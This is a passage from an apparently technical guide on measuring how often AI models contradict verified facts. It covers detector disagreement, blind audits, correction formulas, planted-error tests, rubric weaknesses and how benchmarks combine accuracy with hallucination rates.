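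As a second judge, GPT-5.4 checked the 606 flagged claims and 300 claims that the first detector had accepted as supported, using the same prompt and passages. The two models agreed on whether to flag a claim in 74.2% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.505. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Both figures depend on the mix of claims, two-thirds of which the first detector had flagged. GPT-5.4 disputed only 11 of the 300 accepted claims.

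GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also flagged 113 of the 235 claims that the first detector had wrongly flagged. Counting only the claims that both models flagged would raise the flag precision from 47% to 61%, but it would exclude 50 real errors. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace a human check. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, and may have been prone to missing its own errors.

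**A blind review of accepted claims.** Checking flags can't reveal what the detector missed, so the internist also judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. The sample contained all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed and 89 drawn at random from the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong, and two of the 89. Simply dividing five by 100 would give the disputed claims too much weight, so the researchers weighted each group by its share of the 300:

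(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors involved answers that were close to the verified fact. Two of these answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

**Combining the two checks.** The researchers apply the 3.2% to 14,274 accepted claims and estimate that 452 of them are wrong, with an interval of 95 to 963. It is tempting to add these to the 284 errors that the detector caught and calculate its sensitivity:

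284 ÷ (284 + 452) = 39%

This is valid only if both numbers cover the same pass. The 606 flags and the claims in the blind review came from the first pass. The researchers don't say whether the 14,274 accepted claims also did, or whether they include claims the system rechecked after rewriting an answer. If they include rechecked claims, the detector missed fewer errors in the first pass than estimated, and its sensitivity was higher than 39%. Even if both numbers cover the same pass, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, given the interval for the missed errors.

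If the passes do match, the specificity was close to 98%, yet more than half the flags were false alarms. About 4.1% of the claims that were either flagged or accepted had a flag, while the estimated true error rate was 4.9%, so the misses would outnumber the false alarms. Counting every flag as an error would roughly double the number of errors caught, but the resulting rate might still be too low. An evaluator who checked only the flags and removed the false alarms would cut the rate by about half, moving it further from the true rate.

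False alarms do additional harm when a system rewrites whatever the detector flags. Of the 75 distinct claims that the detector flagged even though they agreed with the guideline, 15 went from correct to wrong when rewritten.

Model calls cost $51.82 for the whole study, including $6.34 for the second judge. The total doesn't include the time people spent on the audit.

### Different detectors, different rates

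Without a human check, the published rate depends heavily on which detector the evaluator chose. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from comments on Reddit. They used two detectors to check whether the comments supported each claim. A version of MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%.

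Both detectors flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate could fall outside this range, since both detectors can miss the same error or wrongly flag the same claim. Agreement between the detectors, measured by kappa, was 0.42 when they checked claims against the comments quoted in the answer and 0.09 when they used comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown. Both found more unsupported claims in answers about finance than in any other subject, so Goyal and colleagues trust the comparison between subjects more than the rates.

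In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even wider spread. They ran five detectors on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions to check whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient detector to as much as 18% with the strictest.

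Most of that difference came from false alarms. The strictest detector accepted only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported. In a closer comparison on 300 sentences, three of the detectors largely agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

The same three detectors were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. They differed mainly in their threshold for counting a claim as supported. Researchers can use human labels to choose that threshold, whereas a majority vote among detectors would only combine their existing thresholds.

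These two studies measured missing support, but detectors' verdicts on what counts as a contradiction also differ from people's. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a human annotator checked verdicts by GPT-4.1-nano on encyclopedia articles that other models had written from memory. In a sample of 33 verdicts of each kind, based on evidence from Wikipedia, the annotator agreed with 94% of the "insufficient evidence" verdicts and 88% of the "supported" ones, but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. In a smaller sample based on other websites, the annotator agreed with seven of ten "refuted" verdicts.

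The disagreements were usually about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or merely didn't mention it. To prevent this confusion, Saeed and Razniewski's prompt allowed "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with the claim, and gave worked examples. A program then changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the model's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. Evaluators can copy both measures, but they still need to check a sample because some disagreements remained.

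The opposite mistake, labeling a contradiction as unverifiable, could matter more. For articles by GPT-5-mini, 1.2% of claims were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. If one in 33 of the unverifiable claims was a contradiction, the contradiction rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%. A sample of 33 claims is too small to rule that out.

### How to audit a detector

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires a large set of known contradictions to estimate the detector's sensitivity. If 2% of claims are contradictions, experts would have to label about 10,000 random claims to find 200. They can't take the 200 from the flagged claims, because the detector has caught all of those and its estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

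An evaluator measuring a single model can instead audit that model's own claims. Suppose experts check all 363 of the assistant's flagged claims and find that 128 are real contradictions. They also check 1,000 of the 7,637 unflagged claims and find four contradictions, which suggests about 31 among all unflagged claims. The total is about 159, or 2.0% of the 8,000 claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.6%.

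This takes 1,363 labels, only 163 more than the 1,200 calibration claims that gave an interval of 0.5% to 3.5%. The result is more precise because experts count the false alarms, which the calibration method estimates from the detector's specificity. But the result applies only to these answers, so a new model needs a new audit.

The audit works as follows:

1. *Save the detector's first verdicts*, with the passages it used, before any system rewrites the answers. Flagged and unflagged claims must come from the same pass.
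2. *Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged claims.* The unflagged sample should include claims marked "unverifiable" as well as those marked "supported", because contradictions can hide in both.
3. *Mix the two samples and hide the verdicts*, so that the detector's opinion doesn't influence the reviewers.
4. *Add unflagged claims that a second detector disputes.* In the cardiology study, these were wrong about twelve times as often as the others. The evaluator must then weight the groups, as the researchers did.
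5. *Have two experts label each claim*, and a third settle disagreements.
6. *Record the cause of each mistake*, such as a missing passage, a unit error or an outdated guideline, so that developers can fix the detector.

Expert labels need checking too. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from AI answers about politics. Their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether "most states" had enough support. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed over 200 claims that the detector had flagged but the specialists had marked as true. They found the flag correct or at least defensible in 60% of these cases.

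*NewsBench* also shows why the calibration claims must resemble the claims being measured. Wilde and colleagues tested their detector on about 300 claims, selected so that 20% were unsupported. Their published scores imply a sensitivity of about 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.73. A detector with that specificity would flag at least a quarter of any set of claims, even if all were true. Yet it flagged only 0.85% to 4.3% of the claims from the four models they compared, so the correction would give negative rates. The test claims were probably much harder to judge than typical ones, so the specificity measured on them can't be used to correct the published rates.

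**Planted errors.** Because real contradictions are rare, researchers often create their own by altering correct claims. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues automated this for whole answers in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. Their system paraphrases a correct answer, then produces four versions, each with more errors than the last. Two evaluators checked the system by comparing its versions with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They gave opposite judgments on only two of the 80 altered pairs, and mostly found no clear difference in quality.

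A planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one. In one example, a system changes the adoption date of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. The altered answer still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A detector could flag the inconsistency without consulting the reference, so whoever plants an error should adjust the rest of the answer to match.

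Goo and colleagues measured how much easy test cases can overstate the share of errors a detector catches. They paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper and set a detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of these mismatches. At that threshold, the detector caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in a human-labelled collection, where the passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

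Planted errors are therefore better for finding a detector's weak points than for estimating its overall sensitivity. The cardiology results suggest planting slightly shifted thresholds, recommendations made stronger or weaker, and the wrong patient group. For the farming assistant, the equivalents would be a dose that is 20% too high, a waiting period shortened by a few days, or a rate meant for another crop. Evaluators should report the share caught for each type, because an average across types depends on how many of each they planted.

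Running the detector several times on the same saved claims shows how consistent its verdicts are. If the tested model generated new answers for each run, the verdicts could vary because of either the model or the detector.

The cardiology researchers recommend running the detector three times when catching errors matters most, but counting every claim that any run flags can make the measured rate less accurate. If the invented detector's mistakes were independent from run to run, three runs would catch over 99% of the contradictions. They would also flag nearly 9% of clean claims, so the flagged rate would rise from 4.5% to 10.5% and the flag precision would fall to 19%. Real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes across runs, so the effect would be smaller. The evaluator should choose the rule for combining runs in advance, then measure sensitivity and specificity for the combined verdict.

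### Can several models share one calibration set?

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator who compares several models will want to calibrate the detector once and apply the same correction to all of them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test claims differ, as long as the detector's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the claim is contradicted. But that chance often depends on the model too. For example, a model that adds conditions to its claims may confuse the detector more than one that writes short, plain sentences.

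Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates when Mistral Large graded the answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
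| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same correction for both models increased the error and produced an interval that clearly favoured the wrong model. The grader's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by *J*, so a small mismatch in calibration causes a large error in the result. Calibrating separately for each model removed the misleading certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

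PPI++ was the only method to favour the right model, though its interval still missed the true difference. It starts from human labels for a sample of the model's own answers and adjusts them using the grader's verdicts on the full set. For a contradiction rate, the formula is:

estimate = contradiction rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged rate in the sample)

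The weight λ is close to zero when the detector is poor, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels.

Fiedler recommends comparing *J* between models before sharing a calibration set, but the shared correction can still mislead when that comparison finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two values of *J* were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

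The comparison is even harder when contradictions are rare. Suppose a second farming assistant also has a true rate of 2%, but the detector's specificity on its claims is 0.96 instead of 0.97. The detector would flag 5.5% of its claims, and the shared correction would give a rate of 3.3%. The second assistant would seem to contradict the facts over 60% more often than the first, even though the two are equally reliable. An evaluator would need about 5,300 clean calibration claims from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-percentage-point difference in specificity.

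The objection is therefore sound for most comparisons of contradiction rates. Auditing flagged and unflagged claims separately for each model takes far fewer labels than proving that the models can share a calibration set. If an evaluator uses a shared set anyway, Fiedler advises reporting the detector's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models.

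## Comparing contradiction rates with accuracy scores

Most published tests report accuracy, so an evaluator often has an accuracy score long before anyone has counted contradictions. Subtracting that score from 100% doesn't give the contradiction rate, because the remainder also includes omissions, abstentions and claims that the reference facts don't cover.

Suppose experts check all 8,000 of the invented assistant's claims. The reference facts support 5,840 of them, contradict 160 and neither support nor contradict the other 2,000. The 1,000 questions have 9,000 reference facts in total. The answers state 4,500 of these correctly, contradict 150 and omit 4,350.

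| Score | Value | One minus the score | What the remainder contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact precision | 73% | 27% | 2% contradicted, 25% unverifiable |
| Fact recall | 50% | 50% | 1.7% contradicted, 48.3% omitted |

One minus precision is more than 13 times the share of claims that are contradicted, and one minus recall is 30 times the share of reference facts that are contradicted.

Precision can also worsen while the contradiction rate improves. If a developer trained the assistant to add 1,000 true claims that no reference fact covers, its precision would fall from 73% to 65%. It would still make 160 contradictions, now among 9,000 claims, so the rate per claim would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

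When a test grades whole answers, the share of answers not marked correct includes partial answers and abstentions as well as wrong answers, so it can be higher than the contradiction rate. It can also be lower, because it leaves out false statements in the explanation of a correct answer, such as the claim about metformin and type 1 diabetes.

### Precision and recall in DG-EVAL

Singh and colleagues compared ten untrained models and several trained ones on 1,197 farming questions. Four of the results show that precision, recall and F1 indicate little about contradictions.

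| Model | Fact recall | Fact precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on golden facts | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.2% | 31.3% | 23.8% |

Training raised the share of GPT-4o Mini's claims that matched no reference fact from 35.7% to 46.7%. Trained models also gave about 40% more facts per answer. If that holds for GPT-4o Mini, the number of unmatched claims in a typical answer rose by about 80%.

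Singh and colleagues accept this loss of precision, which they attribute to the model occasionally adding marginally relevant information. They argue that leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. This argument works only if the extra claims are mostly harmless. The precision scores don't show whether they are, because a tenfold overdose and a true claim about a pest both count as unmatched.

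The small check on pesticide questions found fewer contradictions after training (1.4% against 3.2%), which suggests, but only weakly, that training made contradictions rarer even as it lowered precision. The counts are tiny, the precision scores come from different questions, and the second model that rewrote the trained models' output may have removed some errors. The safest conclusion is that an evaluator can't infer from a fall in precision whether contradictions became more or less common.

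Llama 3 8B reached a precision of 94.2% because its answers contained very little information. Its recall was 13.4%, or roughly one of the about nine reference facts per question. A farmer who needed the dose, the date and the safety interval would usually have to look elsewhere for at least two of them.

High precision puts a useful upper limit on the share of contradicted claims. A contradicted claim shouldn't match any reference fact, so this share can't exceed one minus precision. The limit is 5.8% for Llama 3 8B and 46.7% for the trained GPT-4o Mini, which is too high to be useful. The limit also doesn't hold if the matching step accepts a claim with the right crop and product but the wrong dose.

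F1 hides the difference between saying little and saying much that the reference doesn't bear out. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 235B have almost the same F1, yet about 6% of Llama's claims were unmatched and 69% of Qwen's. (Singh and colleagues note that their prompt may have suited Qwen badly.)

Expert preference doesn't show how often a model contradicts verified facts either. Four agronomists compared answers from the trained and untrained GPT-4o Mini without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model on 203 of 308 questions. They made a single choice per question based on correctness, completeness, specificity, relevance and clarity, so they could prefer a fuller answer even if it contained a wrong dose.

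### Training on scientific papers

Support has also fallen after specialist training in fields other than farming. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models trained on scientific literature with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields, and then listed references for the paragraph.

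One measure checked the claims in each paragraph against a single source, usually the survey paper from which the concept came. On a scale from 0 to 1, five of the seven scientific models scored between 0.02 and 0.07 lower than their base models, and the other two scored about the same as theirs. A second measure checked claims using web search and covered only some of the models. OpenScholar scored below its base model on the first measure (0.628 against 0.650) but above it on the second (0.629 against 0.604).

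The results for references were more consistent. Abu Ahmad and colleagues looked up each cited title in Crossref, a register of publications. All seven scientific models scored lower for real citations than their base models.

Neither measure counts contradictions. A survey paper can fail to support a claim simply because it doesn't discuss the matter, so the study gives no evidence that scientific training makes models contradict established facts more often. It does show that one kind of error is a poor predictor of another. Across six models, most correlations between the measures of support, certainty and citations were close to zero, and even the two measures of support had a correlation of only 0.22.

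The support scores are uncertain. In a pilot with 958 claims, pairs of annotators agreed only modestly on whether the evidence supported a claim (a kappa of 0.30). The measure based on survey papers agreed with the annotators little more than expected by chance (0.05). The web-based measure agreed with them more closely (0.27), but the annotators had mainly used the same search results. The scientific models also differ in their training methods and data, so the comparison can't identify what caused the decline.

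### Accuracy and hallucination in clinical reasoning

If accuracy can't replace the contradiction rate, it might still rank models in the same order. Jang and colleagues tested this with four models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4-mini, on three clinical tasks of 200 items each:

- *MedExpQA* consists of medical exam questions, scored on the contradicted and unverifiable claims in the explanations.
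- *EHRNoteQA* asks about a patient's discharge notes. Here the researchers counted claims that conflict with the notes or with each other.
- The third task is to find unsupported statements in summaries written for patients, and uses the same two counts.

Each model worked alone and in three kinds of team, all copies of itself. In the panel, a moderator kept only the conclusions that at least two of three specialists supported. In the debate, three copies read each other's answers and revised their own. In the hierarchy, three copies proposed answers, three refined them and one wrote the final answer.

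Models with higher task scores hallucinated less. The correlation between task score and hallucination rate was −0.82 on *MedExpQA*, −0.97 on *EHRNoteQA* and −0.89 on the third task. However, these figures are based on only four models, one of which was much weaker than the best. When working alone on the exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B had a hallucination rate of 29.7%, compared with 15.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

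Within a single model, the correlation between score and hallucination ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Each correlation comes from four points, one for each way of working. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so even +0.94 could be due to chance. The results give an evaluator no grounds for assuming that a change which improves a model's accuracy also makes its explanations more truthful. They also don't establish that accuracy and hallucination rise together in some models.

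The team results support the same conclusion. Teamwork improved the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons with the same model working alone. Only 12 of the 36 comparisons showed a change in hallucination rate larger than chance could easily explain. The rate fell in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in the other eight.

Accuracy can also pick the wrong model from a pair. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on *MedExpQA* but hallucinated more:

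| Working alone on *MedExpQA* | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 14.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 11.0% | 15.3% |

Contradictions account for 1.4 points of the five-point gap, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from unverifiable claims, whose number depends on how much the reference texts cover. Even the hallucination rate is a poor guide to contradictions, since DeepSeek's panel had fewer contradictions than the single model but a higher hallucination rate.

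The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. Going from three agents to seven changed little. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answers from drafts that copies of Llama had written in the hierarchy, the contradicted share on *MedExpQA* fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, close to GPT-5.4-mini's own 4.2%.

### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

Many medical tests of language models now score answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points, instead of marking them right or wrong. A model checks the answer against each criterion. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the score drops when a single medical error is added to an answer.

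The experiment started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Without seeing the rubric, another model planted one error, chosen from 13 types, in a copy of each suitable answer. A program checked that the rest of the answer was largely unchanged, and a third model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment. The grader then scored both versions against the same rubric.

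| Test | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The paired AUROC is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A score that always favoured the original would give 1, and a random score would give about 0.5. On HealthBench it is 31.1% + (57.7% ÷ 2), or about 0.60.

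Some of the faulty version's wins are probably noise. When Farrow and colleagues had the same grader score the HealthBench answers again, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs, although the overall shares stayed nearly the same.

The researchers also had three models judge whether any question-specific rubric criterion covered the fact that the planted error changed. The table gives the three types of error that the rubrics detected most often on HealthBench and four of those they detected least often.

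| Planted error | Paired AUROC | Answers with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait when they need urgent care | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 0.761 | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented study or guideline | 0.516 | 95% |

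Doctors who write a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but they can't list every number that a model might get wrong. Wrong numbers were the largest group of real errors in the cardiology audit, so rubrics are weakest at catching a kind of contradiction that models do produce.

A rubric score therefore behaves much like fact recall. An answer earns credit for containing the expected points, and a wrong dose lowers its score only if a criterion mentions that dose. In a separate experiment with known medical errors, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest errors, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

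On HealthBench, rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria often broke ties in favour of the answer with the error.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a clinical pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs. Most disagreements concerned errors such as overconfidence or an invented study, which affect trust in the advice more than the advice itself. Reviewers largely agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change treatment, so the low scores for detecting those errors can't be explained by the errors being trivial.

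**Checking claims against the web.** Farrow and colleagues then took 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. A model split the answers into claims, searched the web for each and flagged any that the results didn't support. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors.

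It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. Others may be false alarms or may mark true claims that the search results didn't cover. Adding this check to a rubric would catch many errors that the rubric misses, but the number of flags would not be a contradiction rate until people had audited a sample.

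Each answer in the experiment contained one planted error, and natural errors may be easier or harder to catch with a rubric. The experiment still shows that an answer can get a high rubric score despite containing a serious contradiction.

### Tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately

Some current tests publish the numbers needed to take the remainder apart. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is the latest version of the factual test by Jackson and colleagues. It reports three figures for each model:

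- *accuracy*, the share of all questions answered correctly
- the *hallucination rate*, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly
- a *net score*, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Subtracting accuracy from 100% would give 21%, because that figure also includes the roughly 9% of questions on which the model abstained or gave a partial answer.

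The same figures imply a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (12 ÷ 21), meaning that the most accurate model gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. LFM3-1.7B answered at most about 8% of all the questions wrongly, a smaller share than Claude Fable 5.2 did, but a model of that size probably did so by declining most of them. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' results on the earlier version of the test was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

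Models with equal accuracy can also give different numbers of wrong answers. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4 had a lower hallucination rate, 64%. It therefore answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

The published breakdown by field uses only the net score, scaled against the other models. A law firm can see which models score highest on legal questions, but not whether those models answer more questions correctly or decline more often. Anyone choosing a model for one field needs the counts of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers in that field.

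For longer work, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports errors separately from completeness. AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing contracts before an acquisition. Three judge models check each document against a rubric. A separate check compares the document with the task's source files to find hallucinations. A hallucination is *material* if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The headline score is the share of tasks on which the judges found that the document met every criterion and the separate check found no material hallucination.

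| System, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Of the top 15 systems, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria and also had the most material hallucinations. A firm that chose it over GPT-6.2 Astra for its extra two points on the rubric would get nearly 30 times as many misleading statements.

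### One combined score or separate numbers

With a combined score, buyers can choose between systems, and developers can judge whether a new version is better than the old one, by a rule fixed in advance. It also discourages shortcuts that improve a single number. A model that declines every question has a perfect hallucination rate but a net score of zero, and an agent that meets every criterion of a legal task but invents a contract clause gets no credit for that task. Artificial Analysis added the hallucination check to the legal tasks because Harvey, the legal AI company that created them, had found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer.

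But every combined score contains a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. The net score can be written in a more general form:

score = correct answers − *k* × wrong answers

The value of *k* is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. Answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong pesticide dose does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, *k* is 9, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

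The choice of *k* can change whether Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% correct and 12% wrong, ranks above or below a hypothetical cautious model that answers 50% correctly, 2% wrongly and declines the rest.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 5 | 19 | 40 |

The cautious model becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. No single value of *k* suits both a pub quiz and a poisons helpline, so anyone who publishes only the combined score chooses *k* for every reader. The weighted rate in *Baichuan-M3* has the same weakness, because it counts an uncertain claim as half a refuted one.

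According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, a general ranking of models by Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations 5%. If both enter the total as plain percentages, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. These weights may be reasonable for comparing general ability, but a hospital would have no reason to adopt them.

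Systems with opposite faults can also get the same combined score. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same headline score on the legal tasks, although one averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and the other 0.03. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. The two faults need different remedies. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with low accuracy that declines to answer when it lacks the information may suit a system that can pass questions to a search tool. If the model guesses confidently instead, the system gets no signal that it needs to search.

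Separate numbers are therefore the better default in specialist fields. Readers can use them to calculate a combined score with their own value of *k*, but they can't recover the separate numbers from a combined score. An evaluator who needs one figure for a decision can still use a combined score if they set the weights before seeing the results and report the separate counts beside it.

### When accuracy is a fair stand-in

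One minus accuracy equals the contradiction rate per answer when four conditions hold:

1. Each question has one correct answer, and the reference contains it.
2. The model always answers, or the evaluator removes abstentions and partial answers from the remainder.
3. The answer contains nothing except the fact being tested.
4. Any answer marked wrong really conflicts with the reference. An answer in different units or with acceptable rounding doesn't.

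Questions about a figure in a company's accounts can meet all four conditions. If a model gives only a number for last year's revenue, a wrong number contradicts the filing. If the model also explains why revenue grew, the answer no longer meets the third condition, and someone has to check the explanation separately. In multiple-choice exams, only the chosen option meets the conditions, so contradictions in the explanations need a separate count.

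Accuracy can also be enough when it is very high. If 99.5% of an assistant's claims match the reference, at most 0.5% can contradict it. An evaluator who only needs to show that the contradiction rate is below 1% then doesn't have to measure it separately, as long as the matching is reliable and the sample is large. At 73% precision, the contradiction rate could be as high as 27%, so the evaluator would have to measure it.

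Accuracy can serve as a rough filter for ruling out weak models before experts spend time on the rest. The clinical results give some support for this, since the weakest of the four models also made the most false claims. But they do not support using accuracy to choose between two strong models or to decide whether an update has made a model safer. Evaluators have to count the contradictions to make those decisions.

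## Grading contradictions by the harm they could cause

A contradiction rate gives a trivial slip and a dangerous mistake the same weight. Experts confirmed 128 contradictions among the invented assistant's flagged claims. One recommends 62 kg of urea instead of 60, while another could poison the people who eat the crop. The experts therefore grade each contradiction by severity, and judge 12 severe.

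### Imagining someone acting on the claim

A claim harms nobody until someone uses it, so the grader has to assume a situation. The evaluator should write down four things before the grading starts:

1. *Who acts on the claim.* An agronomist may recognise a strange dose, but a first-time grower probably won't.
2. *What they would do.* A farmer told to harvest three days after spraying, when the label requires 14, picks the tomatoes early and sells them.
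3. *What would follow.* People eat tomatoes with too much insecticide on them.
4. *Whether anyone would catch the mistake first.* A shopkeeper would correct a wrong bottle size, but nobody tests tomatoes at a village market.

Professionals may not catch a model's mistakes. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which physicians shown wrong model output often missed the errors and made less accurate diagnoses as a result.

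It is safest to grade a contradiction's harm as if nobody would catch it, and to estimate separately how likely someone is to catch it. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists graded each prescribing error as if it had reached the patient. Grades made this way stay valid even if the assistant's users change from agronomists to farmers.

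### Confidence is a different scale

DG-EVAL's prompt grades conflicts by confidence, not by harm. Singh and colleagues, however, define a high-severity contradiction in their results as a dose more than twice the recommended one, and they report at most two such contradictions. The prompt's rules assign a twofold difference only medium to high confidence.

Confidence and severity can point in opposite directions:

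| Claim | Reference fact | Confidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply 62 kg of urea | Apply 60 kg | High, because the numbers don't overlap | Minor |
| You can harvest soon after spraying | Wait 14 days | Medium, because one statement has no number | Severe |

An evaluator who sent only "high" conflicts to the experts would send the urea claim and hold back the harvest claim. The experts should first review doubtful contradictions that would be severe if real.

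A twofold limit is also a crude measure of harm. Some herbicides could damage a crop at one and a half times the right dose, while a double dose of a mild soap spray may do little harm. Read literally, the limit doesn't cover underdoses, although a tenth of the recommended dose could fail to control the pests.

### Scales borrowed from hospitals

Most severity scales began as tools for recording incidents in hospitals. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use five classes from the World Health Organization (WHO):

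| Class | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no treatment needed |
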